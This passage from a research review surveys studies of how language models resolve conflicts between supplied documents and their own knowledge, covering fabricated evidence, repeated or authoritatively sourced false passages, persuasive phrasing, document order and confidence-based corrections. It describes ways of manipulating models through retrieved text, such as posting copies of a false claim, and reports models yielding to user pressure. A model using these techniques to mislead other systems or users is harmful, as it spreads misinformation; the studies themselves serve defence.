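One swapped passage reads, "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT answered that the capital was Washington D.C. A generated passage names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites the French government's website and places the royal palace and the seat of government in Néma, leaving nothing that suggests Paris.

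Xie and colleagues first asked each model questions without supplying documents and had it write the background to each answer. ChatGPT then wrote passages supporting different answers. They discarded passages that didn't clearly support the new answer, and questions on which the model changed its answer when shown its own background text. In the final test, the model chose between its earlier answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

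With swapped passages, the models often kept their own answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2, although the prompt told them to answer from the passage. They accepted most generated passages. When each question came with two passages against the model's answer and none for it, the memorization ratios were:

| Model | Simple facts (%) | Yes-or-no questions that need several steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
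| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 13.0 |
| PaLM2 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7 | 44.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6 | 32.1 |

Swapping one detail in a passage can leave others that contradict it. If someone changes only the year in the brochure to 1899, the text may still say that the tower opened a hundred years after the storming of the Bastille in 1789, which implies 1889. Someone writing a new brochure to fit the false date would leave that detail out.

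Details left over from the original passage could affect the model in two ways. The model might detect the contradiction and discount the passage, as Xie and colleagues suppose. Or the details might just make the old answer more likely, as "Washington Monument" does for "Washington D.C." whatever the rest of the sentence contains. The results for DisentQA favour the second explanation, at least for T5, because its answers from its own knowledge were right more often with an altered passage than with no passage. A model that works this way isn't checking the passage for errors, and details that point to a wrong answer could mislead it.

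Differences between models can't explain the contrast Xie and colleagues found, because the same eight models saw both kinds of passage. But the passages differed in more than coherence. The one about Néma repeats its claim, cites an official website and adds supporting details, while the one about London makes a single statement. Detail seems to matter apart from coherence. When ChatGPT saw one passage supporting its own answer and another supporting an opposing answer, it chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time. That fell to 18.8% when a bare statement of the opposing answer replaced the opposing passage.

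The two kinds of passage also differed in how often they were true. A swap replaces a true name already in the text, so the swapped passages apparently covered only questions that the model had answered correctly. The generated passages also covered questions it had got wrong, and for those, the passage usually gave the correct answer. For example, one model believed that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, but the passage correctly named Otto Preminger, so accepting it was not a mistake.

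GPT-4 had answered about half of the simple questions wrongly, so perhaps only half of its passages were false. Even if every answer it kept was correct, it would have rejected only about 17% of the false passages. The same calculation for PaLM2 gives up to 48%. The mixture of true and false passages therefore can't explain GPT-4's acceptance, but it might explain much of PaLM2's.

### The same false claim in six styles

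Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, separated the claim from the way it is written. Their benchmark, MisBench, has more than 10 million passages on about 431,000 questions. Llama-3-70B wrote the false ones, which are of three kinds:

- **Factual:** the passage gives a wrong answer, as when the brochure gives 1899.
- **Temporal:** the passage gives a different answer and attaches future dates to it, as if a brochure named the company that will run the tower from 2031 to 2036.
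- **Semantic:** the passage describes something else with the same name. A text about an "Eiffel Tower" in Las Vegas could give 1999 as its opening year.

Peng and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3-70B. Each false passage is written in the style of a Wikipedia entry, a news report, a scientific reference, a blog post, technical writing or a confident assertion.

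A model that can identify a false passage when asked may still repeat its claim when answering a question. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified false passages about a single fact as misinformation 91% of the time if it knew the fact and 88% if it didn't. But when the models tested had to answer a question from one such passage, they mostly gave the false answer, with memorization ratios below 20%.

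The detection scores need some caution, because a model could get 100% by calling every passage misinformation. Qwen2.5-3B scored 73% on factual passages about facts it knew, compared with 57% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B. The smallest model is unlikely to be the best judge of truth, so it may just have been more likely to call any passage misinformation.

False passages written as encyclopedia entries or scientific references misled models most on questions about a single fact, such as when the Eiffel Tower opened, while news reports and confident language misled them most on questions that combine facts. To answer where the founder of the company that built the Eiffel Tower was born, for example, a model has to identify Gustave Eiffel and then recall that he was born in Dijon.

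Peng and colleagues don't test why this happens. An encyclopedia entry often states a fact in nearly the same form as the question, so the model may only have to match the two. A news story can lay out the steps from the company to its founder to his birthplace, so the model doesn't have to infer them. That would explain the pattern, but so would an accident of the rewriting, such as news reports that happened to name the false answer earlier. Their charts also use rescaled scores to make the differences easier to see, so the effect of style may be small. A formal style might also have made the false advice in hospital notes more persuasive.

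Peng and colleagues also had the model write its own passage from a Wikipedia description of the subject, then judge whether that passage or the suspect one was more likely to be misinformation. Llama-3-8B's detection rate for factual passages about single facts rose from 18% to 71%. Part of that gain comes from the change in the question, since guessing between two passages would be right half the time. Qwen2.5-14B's rate fell from 72% to 68% on factual passages that required several steps.

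### Fabricated evidence for false news

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, asked each model to rate how credible a claim was, from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief), with and without supporting evidence. The 4,800 false claims distorted real news articles on subjects such as health, technology and sports. "Easy" claims openly contradicted the facts, while "hard" ones stayed close to the article but changed its conclusion.

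GPT-4.1 wrote evidence for each claim, and an automated process then revised it to make it more plausible. The average scores for the hard claims were:

| Model | No evidence | First drafts | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
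| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

The first drafts of the evidence had almost no effect and made some models more sceptical. The revised evidence moved every model above the midpoint of 3, although for easy claims GPT-5 rose only from 1.19 to 2.86, still slightly on the side of disbelief. GPT-4.1 wrote both versions, presumably in equally fluent prose, so fluency alone doesn't persuade these models.

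Wan and colleagues report that scores rose by 93% on average, but this percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same five options ran from 0 to 4, GPT-5's score on easy claims would rise almost tenfold, from 0.19 to 1.86. GPT-5's rise on hard claims is clearer when described as about two points out of a possible four.

Wan and colleagues also conclude that larger models can be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-72B ended with higher scores than Qwen2.5-32B. But the larger model also started higher, and the evidence changed its view less. On hard claims its belief rose by 1.29 points, compared with 1.79 for the smaller model. There is better evidence that reasoning increases susceptibility, since Qwen-turbo started at about the same level with and without reasoning but ended 0.69 points higher with it. They suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether the evidence is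 coherent than to whether it is true, but one model can't establish that.

It is also unclear how many of these cases are knowledge conflicts. A model may never have seen the article behind a claim, and a low score without evidence may show only that it gives unsupported claims low scores in general. Credible evidence is a good reason to believe an unfamiliar claim more, and human experts judged 89.5% of a sample of the evidence credible. Accepting it was therefore hardly gullible by human standards, but the models were still wrong and would mislead users who relied on them.

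The evidence also changed the models' advice. Wan and colleagues asked 800 questions such as "Do I need to get vaccinated?" before and after supplying it. GPT-5's suggestions changed in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 37.6%. The models often replaced cautious advice with riskier advice, such as acting at once instead of waiting for confirmation. In the detailed results, the 29% counts any changed suggestion, although the paper's introduction describes all of these changes as shifts to riskier advice. GPT-5 would probably have changed some of its suggestions if asked twice without the evidence.

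As a defence, Wan and colleagues had another model describe the deceptive intent behind the evidence, and placed this warning before the evidence. With warnings from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's average belief score for hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. But the reported scores are for false claims only, and a warning of deception could just as easily reduce belief in a true claim. They also argue that intent is easy to recognize, because GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim. Honest evidence supports its claim too, so this classification doesn't help a model distinguish it from fabricated evidence.

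### Hedges, commands and certainty

A few words can also make a false claim more or less persuasive. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, phrased false statements about 3,462 facts in 19 ways each. They analysed 16 Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The contexts were short statements, not documents.

Each model had to answer two questions after each statement, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. It counted as accepting the claim only if it answered yes to the false capital and no to the true one. Du and colleagues excluded facts that the model didn't know without the statement, so these cases are true knowledge conflicts. They then ranked the phrasings for each model and tested whether a phrasing's average rank differed from chance. With the brochure's year in place of their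 examples, some of the results were:

| Phrasing | Example | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Remember that the tower opened in 1899. | Higher |
| Talking to a child | Okay sweetie, so the tower opened in 1899. | Higher |
| Formal | The tower's official inauguration took place in 1899. | Higher |
| Supposition | Suppose the tower opened in 1899. | Higher |
| Certainty | The tower definitely opened in 1899. | No significant difference |
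| Hedge | The tower might have opened in 1899. | Lower |
| Question | Didn't the tower open in 1899? | Lower |
| Someone's belief | My brother believes the tower opened in 1899. | Lower |

Emotional appeals and appeals to authority also made models more likely to accept a passage. Models gave less weight to passages that expressed doubt, but no clear extra weight to those that said "definitely". This is reasonable when authors are honest, because they tend to hedge when they're unsure, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest author, who can leave out the hedge.

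Several of the results have little to do with persuasion. "The tower might have opened in 1899" doesn't state that it did, and neither does the sentence about the brother, so a model that still answers 1889 has interpreted them correctly. "Suppose" is an instruction to go along with the claim for now, and "remember" is an instruction to treat it as true, so a model may obey them without accepting the claim as fact. The result for child-directed speech is harder to excuse, because talking to a model as if it were a child has no bearing on whether the claim about the tower is true.

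### Whether the effects appear in real documents

All of these experiments used text written or edited to be false. Augenstein describes a study in which Hagström and other members of her group compared synthetic passages with real fact-checking evidence. They found that synthetic passages exaggerate the effects of some features, including conflict with what the model knows, and also exaggerate *context repulsion*, in which a passage pushes a model away from the answer it supports. Augenstein's summary doesn't name the models or give the size of the differences, but it suggests that models' tendency to keep their own answers in the 2021 experiments partly resulted from the swaps.

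No single feature of the real documents reliably predicted whether a model would use them. Fact-checking articles had a strong influence, which Augenstein attributes to their assertive, direct language and perhaps to their use of several arguments. Models also relied more on evidence published after the claim. They followed long documents less faithfully, whereas ChatGPT in Xie and colleagues' test tended to choose the longer of two generated passages. This may be because generated passages stay on topic even when they are long, unlike real web pages.

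The influence of fact-checking articles is encouraging because fact-checkers write directly and usually get their facts right, so a model that gives more weight to direct writing will often give more weight to true claims. But directness and accuracy go together here only because of who writes such articles now. A fabricated fact-check could use the same direct language, and Wan and colleagues' results suggest that it would also sway a model. The weaker effects in real documents don't contradict those results, since an ordinary search seldom returns text that someone has revised until a model accepts it.

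Coherence probably explains part of the contrast between swapped and generated passages, but no experiment here varied coherence alone. Coherence doesn't explain why FLAN-T5 followed so many random swaps, or why GPT-4.1's first drafts failed to persuade. The drafts suggest that a passage also has to be plausible given the model's other knowledge.

A model that checks whether the brochure's dates agree may therefore catch a careless mistake, even if it has never learned when the tower opened, because 1899 won't fit the other dates. If someone has deliberately rewritten the whole brochure around 1899, the dates will agree, and the model will need another source or its own memory of 1889 to detect the error.

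## Whether repetition and named sources persuade models

A second source helps to expose an error in the brochure only if its writer didn't take the date from the brochure. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about the Eiffel Tower thinks 1889 and 1899 equally likely, and that brochures give the right year 80% of the time. One brochure with 1899 makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of that year. The next document may or may not change them:

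| What the reader sees next | Odds in favour of 1899 |
|---|---|
| The same brochure again | 4 to 1 |
| A second brochure whose writer copied the first | 4 to 1 |
| A second brochure based on separate research, also with 1899 | 16 to 1 |

The repeated brochure and the copied one would contain 1899 whether or not it was right, so they add no evidence. The independent writer would arrive at 1899 in 80% of cases if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, which multiplies the odds that 1899 is right by four.

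A respected name can change how much a document counts as evidence. If the tower's operator publishes the brochure and gets 95% of its dates right, the odds that the brochure's date is correct are 19 to 1 after reading it. But the prompt contains only the operator's name, which anyone can type. If false brochures carry that name as often as true ones do, the name is no evidence that the brochure is true.

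### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested named sources, agreement and repetition separately on 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used invented people, buildings and products so no model could know the answers. In one example, the prompt has two tables about Sarah Kim, a small business owner. The tables are identical except for her date of birth, which is in October 1986 in one and August 1987 in the other. The model has to choose a date by answering A or B.

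They made 7,440 such pairs, and they invented the sources too, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and a user called @GrantedMortal7505. Their measure compares each prompt with a version that names no sources:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model gives the 1986 date a 55% chance when neither table has a source, and 75% when the table with that date is attributed to the registry and the other to a username, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Many models also favour the first or the second table regardless of content, so every pair appears in both orders.

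All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Among named sources, the models overall preferred governments, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and rewording the instruction left the overall order unchanged. Models also preferred newspapers with a high circulation and users with many followers. When Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just choosing the larger number.

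It is sensible to prefer a civil registry for a date of birth if the registry exists, but this one did not, and its name was enough for the models to prefer it. A similar preference might partly explain why models accepted 46% of false recommendations in hospital notes but 9% of false claims from Reddit, though those claims also differed in content.

Models don't always favor the sources they say they trust. In 139 of 195 comparisons, models stated a stronger preference in the same direction as their choices between tables, but in 38 they stated the opposite preference. When the options included "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10% in prompts without sources, although nothing in those prompts could settle Sarah Kim's birthday. Under the fourth view, the models should have reported the disagreement.

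### One weak source shown twice

Earlier studies had found that models follow the majority of their documents, but a majority usually also means more copies of the same text. To separate the two, Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media users in three ways:

| Tables opposing the government's | Average change in preference (points) | Source preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One table that names two users | 6.2 | Government |
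| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from one user | 30.0 | Social media |

The first two rows contain the same evidence, since two users agree in both. A model that weighed evidence would treat them alike and ignore the second copy of the table in the last row. But printing the table twice had a large effect, and a second user's name had a small one. Even that small effect may be too large, because two usernames can belong to one person.

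Models also favored the repeated table when it had no source and the other table did. Telling them to assess the sources' credibility and disregard "simple repetition" reduced the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore their original ranking of sources. Among the Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, it did so only for Llama-3.1-70B.

This makes copying an easy way to influence a model. Someone who can't imitate a civil registry can still post the same false table on two pages and hope that a search system fetches both. Saying outright that a claim is popular may work less well than repeating it, since appeals to popularity made models less likely to accept false medical advice in the Lancet Digital Health study. But the two studies used different models and tasks.

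### Training a model to ignore repeats

Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, to answer as if each table appeared only once. The method uses two copies of the model, a *teacher* that stays fixed and a *student* that learns:

1. The teacher reads a prompt in which each table appears once, and the method records its probabilities for A and B.
2. The student reads the same prompt with one of the tables repeated.
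3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student also trains on prompts without repeats, so that it keeps the teacher's ordinary preferences. The full loss is

0.2 · D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 · D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. A last round of training uses the first term alone.

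The training prompts named only newspapers and private individuals, while the test used governments and social media users. In the test, the fine-tuned model also received an instruction to assess credibility:

| | Before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Change when a table is repeated | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
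| Change when a table is repeated | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The second row gives the paper's main figure, a 79.2% reduction in repetition bias. The first row shows a drawback, as the model also lost more than a quarter of its preference for a government source over none. The training still looks worthwhile. Before it, repeating the unsourced table turned the government source's lead of 29.6 points into a deficit of about 16. Afterwards, the government source should keep a lead of about 12. Against social media, the remaining lead is only about 2 points, so the training is barely enough there.

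The fine-tuning might also teach a model to discount independent evidence. After training, the model treated two tables from two users more like one table naming both, which is right for exact copies. But if two hospitals measured the same thing separately and reported the same result, the second report would be real evidence. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that a retrieval system could delete exact duplicates without any training. Real web pages, however, tend to repeat a claim in new words, and they tested the fine-tuning only on identical tables and one small model.

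### Which document comes first

The order of the documents matters as well. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* measured how much each document contributes to a summary. A small separate model estimates how probable the summary is given every possible subset of the documents, and each document gets credit for the probability it adds on average. Earlier documents contributed more in all seven models tested, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shares for Llama-3.1-8B were:

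| How the documents differ | First document's share (%) | Equal share, roughly (%) | First document's share after shuffling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They describe different people or things with the same name | 69.0 | 34 | 59.0 |
| They give different levels of detail | 38.4 | 19 | 35.3 |
| They take opposing views | 35.0 | 22 | 47.4 |

The last column shows that whichever document came first after shuffling still had the largest share, so the effect can't be explained by the first document in each set happening to be the most useful one. The paper presents this as evidence that shuffling doesn't solve the problem. That is true of any single summary, because some document always comes first, but a system could generate several summaries with the documents in different orders and compare them, which would take more computation.

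These shares come from summaries that should have covered every document, so they don't show how often order makes a model choose a false answer. Other results in the paper suggest that it sometimes does. When Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B read several documents together, their internal activity was closer to what the first document produced alone than to what the others produced alone. When the researchers shifted that activity towards the average for all the documents, accuracy on questions that included misinformation rose from 27.5% to 35.4% for Llama and from 51.8% to 56.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The correction requires access to a model's internals, so users of GPT-5 or Claude can't apply it.

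In a RAG system, the top search result usually comes first in the prompt. If the search engine ranks pages by relevance, a false but relevant page could gain an advantage from coming first.

### Repetition against a known fact

Schuster and colleagues used conflicts between two documents about things that don't exist. This isolates the effect of naming a source or repeating a table, but it doesn't show that either can override what a model knows.

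Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, tested whether repeating a false claim would change the answers of five models that are now very old, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, such as who was swallowed by a whale in the Bible. A simulated user then claimed up to four times that it was Noah, not Jonah. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again and left that exchange out of the conversation, so that polite agreement wouldn't count as persuasion.

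Repetition seemed to persuade the models. ChatGPT lost 1.4 to 1.7 times as many of its correct answers after four turns as after one, and GPT-4 lost 1.4 to 2 times as many. But this ratio can't fall below 1, because the test stopped at the first wrong answer, so the model couldn't recover. A model whose answers vary is also more likely to give a wrong one in four checks than in one. Without a comparison in which the researchers asked four times but made the claim once, we can't tell how much of the increase came from repetition.

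The paper also calls GPT-4 "nearly immune to repetition", which fits the doubling if few of GPT-4's answers changed on the first turn. Arguments worked better than repetition. The researchers compared repetition with logical, emotional and credibility appeals for each of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In one credibility appeal, the speaker claimed to have spent a lifetime studying biblical languages. Logical appeals were the most effective in 15 combinations and credibility appeals in the other five.

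A direct successor, Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, repeated this test on six later models and added notes about who was speaking. One note gave the speaker a supervisory role. The percentages of general yes-or-no questions on which the models resisted persuasion for four turns were:

| Model | No note (%) | Speaker has authority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 82.5 |
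| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.3 | 31.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Authority clearly weakened Llama-3.3-70B's resistance and had a smaller effect on the Qwen models. Mistral resisted more, but it did so with every other note or rewording the researchers tried, so authority probably wasn't the cause. On medical questions, Llama-3.3-70B's resistance fell from 12.7% to 2.4%. The scores average repetition with the three kinds of appeal, so they can't show what repetition does alone. Repetition can hardly have mattered for Llama-3.2-3B, because 82.5% of its changes came on the first turn, before the user had repeated anything. In both studies the claim came from a user in a conversation, and a model may treat a user differently from a document.

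People also rate a claim as more likely to be true if they have come across it before, even when it contradicts what they know. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small models for this effect. Each model played a social media user who read five short feeds, each containing the same statement. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, and in separate runs for importance, sentiment and interest.

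Only Gemma-3-4B showed the effect as psychologists define it. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements higher on everything, as if it just favoured familiar statements, and Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings tended to fall. Repetition didn't change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. In the three models that responded, statements with low ratings gained the most. That is worrying if those statements were false, although statements already rated near 7 had little room to rise. The researchers didn't check which statements the models knew to be true or false, so this is weaker evidence about known facts than the whale question.

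Stronger models may resist simple repetition but still yield to other kinds of pressure. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first rejected a flat Earth, but conceded that "The Earth is flat" after the user turned the dispute into a matter of personal trust. One conversation doesn't show how often this happens, and the model may have been playing along.

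Training can also make models harder to persuade. After fine-tuning on examples of successful persuasion, GPT-4o-mini resisted false claims 98.6% of the time in Huang and colleagues' test, and Mistral-7B's resistance rose from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14%. These scores don't show whether the models still accept corrections. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, by Tan, Chin and colleagues, therefore tests misleading and corrective persuasion together. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27.3% of a set of difficult knowledge questions correctly.

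## Whether a model's confidence tells it when to resist a document

Weighing a supplied document against memory works only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and if that confidence affects which answer it gives.

Good *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, doesn't guarantee even the first condition. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One is 70% confident in every answer. The other is 96% confident in 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 44% confident in the rest, of which 22 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first model's confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't indicate which answers to defend and adds nothing to the prior in the odds equation.

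### ClashEval's altered documents

ClashEval, which Wu and colleagues built in 2024, was an early test of both conditions. GPT-4o wrote its roughly 1,300 questions from real pages on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and the dates, names and places in Wikipedia articles. Wu and colleagues then altered the answer in each document by graded amounts. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

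When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o gave the document's answer instead in 60.8% of cases. The rate was 62.6% for GPT-3.5, 52.9% for Llama-3, 49.0% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 40.1% for Claude Sonnet and 31.3% for Claude Opus.

Models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from the truth, so a brochure that gave 1989 for the tower would mislead them less often than one that gave 1909. But a model is more likely to accept a drug dose that a document has raised by half than one it has multiplied by ten, and the smaller error could still harm a patient.

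Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. The pattern held in all six subjects, with slopes ranging from −0.1 to −0.45. Raising a model's confidence from 10% to 90% would therefore lower its adoption rate by 36 percentage points at the steepest slope, but by only 8 at the shallowest.

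It is less clear that the confidence was deserved. For GPT-4o, the averages by subject were:

| Questions | Confidence without a document (%) | Right without a document (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 46.9 | 8.8 |
| Sports records | 49.8 | 62.8 |
| Years | 77.3 | 54.0 |
| Drug doses | 81.8 | 57.8 |
| Names | 84.7 | 44.5 |
| Places | 87.7 | 57.5 |

GPT-4o was about as confident on news as on sports records, but it was right seven times as often on sports records. A rule such as "keep any answer above 50% confidence" would therefore discard many correct sports records and keep many wrong names. These averages don't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a subject, where it may do better.

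### Comparing token probabilities

Wu and colleagues also tried to make models use their confidence better. The model answers once without the document and once with it, and their correction keeps the answer with the higher average token probability.

Suppose a model answers 1889 with an average probability of 0.90 without the brochure, and 1899 with an average probability of 0.97 when given the brochure. The correction chooses 1899, which is wrong. The comparison favors the document because a model copying a year from a page nearly always assigns it a high probability. Wu and colleagues found that probabilities without a document were spread almost evenly, while those with a document were heavily skewed.

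They therefore compared percentiles. If closed-book probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 0.90 is higher than about 90% of them. If most probabilities with a document are above 0.95, then 0.97 might be higher than only 40% of those. The 90th percentile is higher than the 40th, so the corrected system gives the closed-book answer, 1889.

The results for GPT-4o were:

| | Took a false document over a right answer (%) | Kept a wrong answer over a true document (%) | Accuracy (%) |
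|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61 | 4 | 62 |
| Raw probabilities | 39 | 9 | 69 |
| Percentiles | 21 | 17 | 75 |

The published error rates are half those in the table, apparently because Wu and colleagues divide each error count by the total number of conflicts of both kinds. The accuracy figures weight the two kinds equally. At the error rates in the table, the percentile version chooses the wrong source less often than uncorrected GPT-4o as long as the document is right in fewer than about three quarters of conflicts.

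The percentile version does worse above that level because it ranks both sets of answers on the same scale, so it tends to choose the closed-book answer about half the time, however good the documents are. But trusting documents less doesn't fully explain the gain. When Wu and colleagues returned to closed-book answers at random, often enough to match the percentile version's rate of keeping wrong answers, accuracy was only 57.5%. Token probabilities therefore contain information about which answer is right, and GPT-4o made poor use of it on its own.

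### Famous and obscure facts

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a more recent study, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used popularity in place of confidence, on the theory that a model learns a fact better when the subject appears more often in its training data. He sorted 450 questions about subjects such as films and books into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. The least popular group had 27 to 373 views and the most popular had 2,893 to 492,490.

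Each model first answered the questions with no document. It then saw a single false sentence followed by the question, as if someone had typed "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. When did the Eiffel Tower open?" In another version, the model's closed-book answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation. The user then wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and repeated the question. The percentages of replies that gave the false answer were:

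| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

The last two columns divide the replies given after the model's own answer. Popularity clearly mattered in these replies for every model except Gemini. In the statistical model for Claude, a hundredfold rise in page views cuts the odds of following the false sentence to about a sixth. If Claude follows it 95% of the time for an obscure film (odds of 19 to 1), it would follow it about 76% of the time for a film with a hundred times the views. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it evaded the question, giving neither answer in a quarter of its replies.

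The prompt behind the 99.1% doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a source to use, a claim to check or a premise to accept. Answering from the sentence is a reasonable guess about what the user wants, so the figure doesn't show that Claude believes almost anything. Claude followed the false sentence less than 8% of the time when a prompt told it to use its own knowledge. It had also answered only 52% of the questions correctly without a document, so in about half of the cases the false sentence didn't replace a correct answer.

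Luo and colleagues used only questions that the models reliably answered correctly. They found that GPT and Claude kept their own answers more often than the other models, while Gemini was closer to the open-weight models. Every model was much more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict to the user. But models flagged the conflict least on the psychology questions, where documents misled them most.

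*Three Regimes* needs some caution as a source, too. It is a preprint by a single author, and its reference list contains mistakes. One entry has the identifier of Xie and colleagues' *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* but a different title and lead author. The paper claims to resolve four contradictions in earlier research, including one between that entry and Xie and colleagues' paper, so both sides of that contradiction may come from the same study. The discussion also states that GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 94.6% of the time for well-known facts, but the detailed results give that figure for obscure facts. Those results are consistent with each other, but nobody else can check them until the promised data is released.

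### Committing to an answer first

Claude's fall from 99.1% to 85.1% suggests that a model defends an answer more once it has given it, but the wording of the prompt could also have caused the fall. The prompt with the earlier answer also contained the words "New source disagrees", which pointed out the conflict and invited the model to judge it.

Another version of the prompt put the earlier answer in the user's message, as "You said", before the false sentence. Claude then followed the false sentence 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%, much closer to the original rates. An answer in the model's own turn may be more convincing than a user's report of one, but this prompt also lacked the warning about a new source, which could also explain the difference.

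*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded its confidence from the token probabilities. The next prompt gave advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's stated accuracy. Gemma's first answer was either visible or replaced with "xx", and nothing else of substance changed. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

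The same experiment shows how confidence affects the decision. With two options, a model should accept contrary advice only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With the first answer hidden, Gemma gave in far too easily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy (%) | Should switch if confidence is below (%) | Usually switched if confidence was below (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 77 |
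| 60 | 60 | 92 |
| 70 | 70 | 96 |

Unless it was at least 77% sure of its own answer, Gemma usually followed an adviser who was right only half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than guessing. Its confidence did influence its answers, and without advice it was almost perfectly calibrated, but it gave contrary advice too much weight. On average, its confidence fell about two and a half times as far as Bayes' rule would justify.

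Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. With no advice, the visible answer raised its confidence about 21 points above the justified level, although the answer contained no new evidence. With contrary advice, the two errors partly cancelled. Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. Seeing the answer therefore brought Gemma's confidence closer to the justified level in this test, but only because it otherwise gave contrary advice too much weight.

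Gemma didn't just copy its earlier answer. The researchers asked it a simple question, which of two numbers was even, and showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was really its own. Catching such an error may be much harder when a model can't work out the right answer from the question.

Other work suggests that commitment to an earlier answer can influence a model even when that answer provides no evidence. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models were more likely to adopt a position on a moral question if the prompt presented it as their own past judgment, even though they hadn't originally preferred it. The effect was large in older models and much weaker in newer ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's earlier turn and found that this word shifted its answer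 to a different question.

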